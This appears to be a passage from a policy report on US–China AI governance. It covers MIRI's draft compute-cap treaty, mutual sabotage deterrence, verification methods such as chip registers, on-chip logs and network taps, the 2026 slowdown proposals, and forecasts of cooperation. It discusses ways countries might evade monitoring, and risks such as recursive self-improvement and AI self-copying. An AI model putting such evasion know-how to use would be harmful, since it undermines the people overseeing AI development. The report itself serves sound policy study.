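| Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

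The cap of 10²⁴ (one trillion trillion) operations is less than a third of the compute that Epoch estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and about one sixty-sixth of its estimate for GPT-5. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. The researchers would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

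Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own enough to break the rule by accident. Running at full capacity, the chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. By comparison, the American rule on remote access lets a Chinese company rent the equivalent of about 750 H100s before its supplier needs a licence.

The same cap would apply to both countries but leave them unequal. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the best American ones took far more than 10²⁴ operations to train, but Chinese developers could no longer train models of that size to catch up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the treaty's drawbacks, but Chinese negotiators could reasonably complain that the cap would preserve part of that lead.

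Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet want such a treaty. They suggest starting with a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. The two governments would later notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate the caps.

### How better algorithms loosen a cap

If a treaty set a cap of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap in MIRI's draft, a data centre with 10,000 chips would take about 289 days to reach it. This assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum speed on 16-bit numbers. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the cap in 25 million seconds.

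Training methods also improve. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years the same data centre would need a ninth of the operations, or about 32 days, to reach the same ability.

After two years, a cap left at 10²⁶ operations would allow models that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ at signing. Negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ to keep it equally strict. Training efficiency also improves unevenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold on its own.

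The same trend makes the chips that a treaty leaves unmonitored more capable. Sixteen H100s that need two years to match a 10²⁴-operation model with today's methods would need only 81 days with methods two years more advanced. To keep that time at two years, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to fewer than two, and inspectors would soon have to consider ordinary office computers.

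Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training. Their draft covers research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. By the draft's estimate, the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models.

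This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with common hardware could explore a new approach unnoticed. A US ban on publishing research would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether it had that power.

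The draft's process for adjusting the cap is also weak. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Without both approvals, the cap would return to its previous level and continue to become less effective as algorithms improved.

### Inspections, penalties and the veto

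Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to list its larger groups of chips and move them into declared facilities. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. If evidence pointed to a secret site, inspectors could demand entry within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

These surprise inspections would need the consent of an Executive Council, which would start with two members, the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch tried to remove this kind of veto in 1946, but the Soviet Union would not agree. Scher and colleagues accept the veto, but they expect each government to watch the other with its own spies and satellites. Their proposal would also require the technical body to give both governments everything it learns.

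The penalties would begin with closer monitoring, the surrender of chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include hacking a forbidden project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centre. A member could act on credible evidence without asking the council first, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack.

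Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. But Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons. If American aircraft bombed a data centre in Inner Mongolia, a treaty clause would be unlikely to stop Beijing from responding. The penalties are therefore less believable against the United States and China, which would run the treaty, than against smaller countries.

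A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but first it would have to hand over or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its chipmaking machines. It would also remain open to attack if it resumed dangerous work. A government that had decided to race would have little reason to give up its chips and machines before leaving. The draft mentions a stronger option, in which each country could permanently disable the other's chips remotely. But either government might fear that its rival would do so during a war over Taiwan.

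### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, relies on threats without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country close to superintelligence endangers every other country, whether it controls the system or loses control. Its rivals would try to stop it by corrupting its training runs with cyberattacks or, if that failed, by damaging its data centres.

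The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on how attacks would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway and that such measures could turn those threats into deterrence. Katzke and Futerman saw the same incentive to attack but treated it as a reason not to race.

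Sabotage has a clear advantage over MIRI's treaty because it requires no agreement, but threatening it works only if the rival believes the threat. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), questioned whether such a threat would be credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later argued that neither country could hit the other's AI programme hard enough without using nuclear weapons. A large developer can spread its work over many sites and keep copies of its models, so a failed training run might set it back only a few weeks.

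The attacker also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries cannot reliably see how close their rivals are. A government could mistake an ordinary model for a dangerous one and attack needlessly, or wait too long. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares deterrence with earlier proposals for an enforced ban, which assume there is a level of progress that other countries can detect and interrupt in time. Deterrence depends on the same assumption, so it does not avoid the problem of verification.

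A forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects that mutual sabotage does not settle into a Nash equilibrium and invites miscalculation. The comparison with nuclear weapons does seem weak here. A country that starts a nuclear war expects its own destruction, but a country that ruins a rival's training run may expect only to lose one of its own, and it might welcome that exchange if it is behind.

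*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, since fear of sabotage could slow both countries. But it argues that deterrence probably could not hold AI back permanently and could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and every crisis would become more dangerous.

The proposal also depends on whether governments believe that superintelligence leads to world domination, which Wildeford lists as the proposal's first claim in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A leader who accepts this might risk a war to stop a rival's data centre, but one who thinks of AI mainly as a way to modernise factories would not. China's official plans suggest that Beijing is closer to the second view.

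### The calls to slow down in 2026

American AI executives proposed milder measures than a ban or sabotage. An open letter in July called for a slower pace, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must slow itself down. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Musk, who owns its competitor xAI, quickly supported him.

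In the essay, Amodei also renewed his call to deny China chips and chipmaking machines, and asked Washington to act against smuggling and remote access. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the plan within two days. From Beijing's perspective, the plan would let American companies slow down at a pace they chose while the US government forced China to slow down.

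Amodei went further on 30 November, announcing that Anthropic would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the company's models to safety and security work, and that smaller research projects continued. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the American lead over China is four to eight months, six weeks is between a sixth and a third of it.

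Amodei wants federal law to require similar caution from every developer, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The government could temporarily halt a model that was too powerful to contain. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train the next ones, a delay meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. He also supported three bills to tighten export controls.

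A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that even a perfectly obedient system could become too advanced for anyone to control. Such a limit would be hard to put in a treaty because inspectors could test a model's ability only after somebody had built it. MIRI's researchers chose to count operations instead for the same reason.

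None of these American proposals would bind Chinese companies. Their supporters hope for cooperation abroad, but CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

### The reply from Hong Kong

Two days after the November essays, Chinese experts discussed them at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as opposing restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".

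Gong Ke thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. His suspicion of motives is understandable, because Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and tighter export controls would hurt its Chinese competitors. But Anthropic's delay also hurt Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI's own slowdown had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

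Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, agreed with Amodei about the danger but not the remedy. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Xue thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun and would rather monitor models' behavior continuously than slow their development.

The two sides were closer on this subject than the headlines suggested. According to The Free Press Journal, Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's waiting period targets much the same systems, so a narrow rule on AI that builds AI might interest both countries more than a general slowdown. However, the speakers were advisers and scholars, and the Chinese government has not endorsed even a narrow rule.

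### What a verifier needs to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the work a country declares is what it claims to be and follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. An agreement needs several verification methods because a satellite, for example, can help to find a hidden data centre but reveals almost nothing about the software in a known one.

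The next table uses estimates by Scher and colleagues, who assume less precise arithmetic than in the example above. This makes each chip about two and a half times faster.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

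A hidden centre with 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's cap in little more than a day. Inspectors would therefore have to find it during construction or notice that the chips were missing, because even an inspection at 24 hours' notice might come too late.

### Chip registers

A register would list where each chip is and who owns it. Inspectors would compare the list with the sales records of companies such as Nvidia, and a shipment that appeared only in the sales records would suggest a hidden data centre. Manufacturers and distributors already have most of these records, but no international register exists.

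A full register would show each government how much compute the other had and which military or intelligence agencies were buying it. Scher and colleagues would let foreign inspectors check only samples of the sales data.

Past smuggling leaves a serious gap in any chip register. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and one million H100s had probably entered China by 2025. A tenth of the lower figure would be enough for the 10,000-chip centre in the table. A register also depends on factories reporting their output honestly, including those that make Huawei's chips. The draft would place inspectors at chip plants and stop production at any plant they could not monitor.

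### Satellites and power data

Satellites and aircraft can spot large data centres by their buildings, substations and waste heat. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw seven megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of about that size. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

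This method already exists and exposes little that governments cannot see today. But a factory that uses enormous amounts of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, could hide a data centre, so inspectors might have to visit smelters to check that they were still making aluminium.

### Inspectors inside data centres

Inspectors could recognise a large data centre on sight, count its chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and install cameras and seals that show if anyone has moved the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used such methods, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. No comparable inspections of AI data centres exist.

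Counting chips does not show how they are used, but inspectors could make some forbidden uses impractical by connecting the chips with slower cables. Training on many chips usually requires them to exchange data very quickly. Answering users' questions requires much less speed, so slower cables would hinder training while still allowing models to answer questions. This method may become less effective because developers increasingly train models on answers that the models themselves generate, and this kind of training looks more like ordinary use.

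Access also exposes secrets such as model weights and the layout of military computing, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The draft would allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, but each country would probably suspect the other of hiding forbidden work at those sites.

### Devices that report on chip use

The most informative checks would come from hardware that records what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues examine three versions.

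Security features inside the chips could keep a log of the programs they run. This method would have the smallest margin of error, but each country would have to trust the chips' maker. Beijing has questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, and Washington would have as much reason to doubt a log from a Huawei chip. Many existing chips might also need replacing. MIRI's draft relies on an outside estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that a hostile government could not easily defeat, and that weaker versions could be ready in months.

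A network tap would copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the work the operator declared. Engineers could add taps to some existing data centres, and both governments could examine the devices first. But the taps would handle extremely sensitive data, and nobody has shown that they can reliably detect a disguised training run.

Sensors could instead measure electricity use while inspectors checked samples of the declared work. During training, the developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the data used in each interval. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random and repeat the calculations on a small computer cluster that both countries guarded. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals and inspectors repeated 100 of them, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

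That test covers only work the developer has declared, so the power meter has to show that the chips did no other work. At a centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000 of them, which could reach 10²⁴ operations in just over two days.

All three versions are meant to show a foreign government whether the centre followed the rules without revealing the model, data or code. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that a deal would always be possible if inspection could do this. But Baker and colleagues conclude that a determined country could probably defeat the devices until engineers make substantial progress. They recommend running trials with willing companies and paying experts to attack the designs before any treaty relies on them.

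### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People can reveal things that satellites and sensors miss. Under MIRI's draft, members would have to protect anyone who reported a violation, cancel secrecy contracts that prevented reporting, and offer asylum to the person and their family. Inspectors could also interview engineers and look for contradictions in their accounts. These methods need no new technology, although no international programme uses them for AI. They expose less about a company's models than a network tap does, but an informant could also disclose other secrets.

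Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for finding foreign projects of every size. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A calculation for a project about the size of DeepSeek-V3, whose technical paper had 199 authors, supports the more optimistic view. If each of 200 people in a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87%.

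This calculation leaves out conditions that helped keep the Soviet biological weapons programme largely hidden for years despite its huge staff. The state controlled travel and information, and most workers knew only their own part or believed they were defending their country. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would take a greater personal risk than an American one, so the method could be more effective against the United States than against China.

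Spying can fill some of the gaps in verification. Both governments do it already, but neither can easily show its evidence to others without revealing the source.

No single method has to be very reliable. In the earlier worked example of a race, inspection deterred cheating once the chance of catching it early reached about 35%. Three independent methods that each had a 15% chance would together have a 39% chance. The methods would not be fully independent in practice, because a government running a secret project could falsify its register, brief its engineers for their interviews and choose the best-hidden site.

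### Safety research that rivals could share

The United States and China could work on some of these tools long before they agreed on limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares fields of research by the risk that joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival the opportunity to do harm. It finds research on verification and shared protocols the most suitable for cooperation.

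Verification tools suit joint work because secrecy makes them less useful. Both governments have to trust a tamper-proof case or a power meter, so each will want to examine the design. Baker and colleagues call for openly published chip security designs, which engineers in either country could try to break. Such designs do not make a model more capable, though better chip security might also help a military protect its own computers.

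Testing protocols can be almost as safe to share. The two countries could agree on how skilled a tester should be and how many attempts they should make before declaring that a model cannot help build a biological weapon. They would not have to exchange the test questions, which might themselves be dangerous, or their best models' answers. Scher and colleagues suggest common standards for testing for such risks and for releasing open-weight models. These standards would matter most for Chinese developers, who openly release more of their leading models.

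Another modest task, which Gong Ke proposed in Hong Kong, is to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each country must report. This would support the incident channel without requiring access to either country's models.

Research on how to make models follow instructions is harder to share because it is often dual-use, as RAND noted in its study of nuclear locks. Methods for understanding a model's internal workings could also help engineers train a stronger one. Each country wants the other to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous models, but neither would explain how it protects its own models from the other's spies.

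Measuring recursive self-improvement may be the most useful joint project. Amodei and Xue Lan both think recursive self-improvement has begun, and neither country could enforce a limit on it without a way to measure it. Researchers could develop a common test of how much of a developer's research its AI systems do without human direction. Each country could try the test at home before deciding whether to show the results to the other.

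## Expert judgments and forecasts of US–China cooperation

Most specialists who have commented on the 2026 talks expect the United States and China to keep discussing AI risks, and perhaps to exchange information about testing and accidents. Very few expect a treaty limiting AI development soon. Numerical forecasts are rare, come from small groups, and predate the 2026 summits.

### Exchanges without a bargain

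In their July 2026 commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend regular meetings between the two governments' technical experts. The experts would compare how they test for a few dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could disable critical infrastructure. The two governments would not trade concessions. The idea comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, who calls it "parallel" action. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest the Lima statement as a model for any resulting understandings.

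An exchange like this needs no inspectors, because neither side has promised anything it could secretly break. For the same reason, it could do little to slow a race. A government might copy a better test for biological risks, but it would be much less likely to hold back its best models without knowing its rival was doing the same.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep three subjects out of the talks: export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to stop publishing its models' weights. Access became contentious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. The company let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to protect their systems, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

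Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thought the prospects for cooperation were much better than in 2024 because China had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. His evidence includes tests by the Shanghai AI Lab, whose results an Anthropic co-founder described as similar to Anthropic's. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) gives figures from Concordia AI, a research group, that partly support him. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year.

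Several experts set modest goals for the first meetings. At a Brookings discussion in October, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, which could begin with facts already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts an agenda that covers at least cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. It includes loss of control and recursive self-improvement, the risks that most worry supporters of a slowdown, only in its most optimistic scenario.

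Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, supports talks for a less cooperative reason. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her saying that talks would help the United States see where Chinese AI is going and understand its vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less in the meetings.

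Other proposals aim to prepare for a time when more cooperation is possible. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), which appears to reproduce the abstract of a RAND paper, proposes five lines of effort to preserve the option of working with China later. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, likewise want the US government to speed up work on verification technology. Such preparation can be worthwhile even if an agreement is unlikely, because some verification devices would take years to develop, and governments that waited until they wanted a treaty might have no way to check compliance.

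### Red lines and rules of conduct

Experts disagree more about whether the two governments could agree to forbid certain acts. Paul Triolo thinks the dialogue could define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, think this is too much to expect in the next phase. They would postpone red lines until the two sides had built some trust.

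Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang published more specific proposals shortly before the September summit. As The Straits Times reported, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would also forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different levels of automation.

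Trump and Xi agreed to an incident channel a few weeks later but did not adopt these red lines. This suggests that a rule of conduct is harder to agree on than a channel for messages. Officials had little time, however, so the governments may not have rejected the red lines.

### Why few expect a treaty

Chan told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said in October that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He thinks the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data such negotiations would need. He considers standards and guidelines more realistic.

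MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that the dialogue should aim for some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. But after the September summit, he said its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He does not think tighter export controls would rule out cooperation on safety.

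The usual objection in Washington is that China cannot be trusted. After the May summit, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The risk of theft depends on what the two sides discuss. A list of incidents reveals little worth stealing, but a detailed account of how a company secures its models could reveal a great deal. Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, were more open to talks, so the disagreement does not follow party lines.

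David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected to a slowdown because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His claim about verification is too sweeping for counting chips, but fair for current methods of checking what the chips are doing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told AP that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but she thought the presidents could still help by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

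The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects more broadly that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, and that the real contest is over inputs such as compute and talent. It also argues that China, being behind, gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. The argument about counting is weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which would cap compute. The argument about China's motives applies mainly to an agreement that China could break unnoticed.

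Experts have paid less attention to an agreed division of technology. The nearest idea they discuss is trading chip controls for safety commitments. Singer thinks Washington should reject such a trade and calls a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose it. These judgments concern what the United States should do rather than what Trump might do, and his administration has already traded chip exports for minerals.

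### Chinese assessments

Chinese specialists also doubt that a broad deal is possible. In comments that AI Safety in China collected around the May summit, Xiao Qian called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommended work on narrow problems instead, such as joint exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency. Sun Chenghao suggested that other nuclear powers should join the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

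Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets conditions that American proposals often leave out. She wants both sides to share methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but says China would not accept a passive role in a system the United States defined. She also wants developing countries to help set the rules, and warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange.

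According to The Korea Times, the state television account Yuyuan Tantian has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Some American proposals give grounds for this concern. Fist and Khan, for example, recommend extending the American lead partly to gain leverage in international negotiations.

These writers do not speak for the Chinese government, and people who disagree with official policy may be less willing to publish. Their support for talks is still useful evidence because it matches what officials have said. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, called for the two countries to "check brakes before setting off".

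### Numerical forecasts

The forecasting site Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a single probability. In March 2024 it opened the question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which counts any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A related Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed*, requires only that both countries sign one. The October 2025 figures below come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, and the October 2024 figures come from an earlier version of the first question.

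| Question | Date | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are parties | 8 October 2024 | – | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are parties | 4 July 2025 | – | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are parties | 15 October 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | – |
| Both have signed | 22 January 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both have signed | 15 October 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

These questions are worded broadly enough to count a United Nations treaty that both countries joined, or a treaty that only monitored AI. The incident channel of 2026 probably would not count, since it is not a treaty. If 16% is a fair estimate for all such treaties by 2030, the estimate for a treaty that caps training must be lower, so Chan's "very, very unlikely" is compatible with the Metaculus figure.

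The United States is more likely to sign a treaty than to become a party to it, because the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. The United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate has never approved it.

The October 2025 figures for becoming parties imply a chance of about 4% a year until 2030, then about 2% a year until 2035. The forecasters may have thought the best opportunity would come soon, perhaps before AI became too powerful to control or too valuable to limit. But there were only 22 forecasters, so a few odd answers could produce the same pattern.

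The estimates for signing fell sharply during 2025, the first year of Trump's second term. His opposition to global AI rules is one likely reason, though the addition of seven people to the forecast may also have contributed. The figures predate the announcement of Mythos, the break-in at Hugging Face and the three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what forecasters believe now.

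None of these questions covers the survival of the incident channel, a ban on AI attacks on power grids, or an agreed division of AI markets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project on more modest measures. The project asked Metaculus's professional forecasters how likely various confidence-building measures on AI and nuclear weapons were to succeed.

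Forecasters were much more confident about trade. A Good Judgment Open (2025) question asked when the United States and China would next reach an agreement on tariffs or export controls, and a joint statement counted as an agreement. The final forecast gave a 51% chance of an agreement before 25 July 2025 and 97% before 14 November. The question closed on 11 June and resolved to the earliest answer option. Forecasters evidently thought small trade deals were far more likely than an AI treaty, but they did not have to predict how long the deals would last.

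### Public opinion

Surveys measure general attitudes more than support for any particular agreement. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked nearly 24,000 adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% said they did, compared with 39% in the United States. The survey was online, so its Chinese sample probably overrepresented educated people from cities.

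Americans have become somewhat more supportive of cooperation with China. In a July 2025 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey of about 2,100 American adults, 53% said the United States should cooperate and engage with China rather than work to limit its power, up from 40% a year earlier. The question was not about AI, and people who want more trade with China might still oppose sharing information about advanced models.

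In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none at all. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and the survey does not show whether respondents would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Together the polls suggest that American voters would tolerate talks and might welcome limits. Chinese leaders seem to face less public pressure to slow AI down, and they are also freer to ignore it.

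### The record of unofficial talks

Scholars, former officials and company staff from the two countries have discussed AI for years in track-two talks, where they don't speak for their governments. The best-known series, between Brookings and Tsinghua University, began in October 2019 and has run for 12 rounds. The talks continued through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay from China Focus, Yaqi Li attributes their survival partly to private funding.

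The most tangible product of the dialogues between Brookings and Tsinghua is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024, with American and Chinese definitions side by side. It does not commit anyone to a policy, but it can prevent negotiators from agreeing to a phrase they understand differently. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five red lines, including one against AI systems that copy themselves without permission.

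Unofficial groups have since moved on to harder subjects. In November 2026, 12 researchers from China and the West published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the two countries might check shared commitments and how far such cooperation could go. Scholars can use such papers to test ideas that would be awkward for officials to propose.

The results of these talks seldom reach policymakers. Li writes that the American scholars who take part and the experts who brief Congress on competition with China belong to largely separate circles. There is no channel, for example, for using the glossary in the work of NIST, the US standards institute. Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes it harder for Americans to tell a personal opinion from an official message.

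In an earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the two commentators say the Brookings–Tsinghua talks helped prepare the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That is plausible, but the unofficial talks had begun more than four years earlier, and they continued during the two-year gap in official talks that followed. Meetings between scholars are therefore a poor guide to when governments will meet.

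The scholars' agenda may be a better guide to what governments will discuss. Scholars proposed a line of communication for AI incidents before the presidents agreed to one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that an American group spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 discussing AI's dangers, and concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. In May, the presidents agreed to hold such a dialogue. But scholars propose many more measures than governments adopt, and officials could have thought of a hotline on their own.

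Some informed observers were too pessimistic about official talks. Li wrote that no bilateral framework for AI might follow during Trump's presidency. In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, published in his China newsletter shortly before the September summit, Bill Bishop called for an official dialogue led by Bessent and He Lifeng but doubted that the politics would allow it. Bessent and He discussed AI within days. There is no public report of the promised November round, so it is too early to say that the doubters were wrong about a lasting dialogue.

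### Events that would change the odds

A serious AI accident could make both governments more willing to act. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement of Mythos the turning point for restarting official talks, though that warning came from a model's abilities, before any disaster. But alarm may fade before negotiators can finish a treaty, so it is more likely to produce a quick measure, such as a stronger incident channel. An accident whose effects crossed the border could also make cooperation harder if the harmed country believed it was an attack.

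Experts disagree about how a change in the American lead would affect cooperation. If Chan is right that Trump approves talks partly because he is confident of the lead, rapid Chinese progress could make him less willing. Fist and Khan also see a longer lead as helpful because it gives the United States more leverage and time. Li, by contrast, argues that as the two countries' abilities converge, they face the same risks and gain more from understanding them together. These views may all be right about different agreements. A country confident of its lead can exchange safety research without much risk to that lead, but may see less need to accept limits on its own AI.

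A crisis over Taiwan would probably do the most damage. Daily Sabah's *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand* reports that Xi urged the United States at Shenzhen to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and warned that relations could otherwise suffer. China suspended maritime safety talks over Taiwan in 2022, and it could suspend the AI dialogue too, just when misread cyber incidents were most dangerous.

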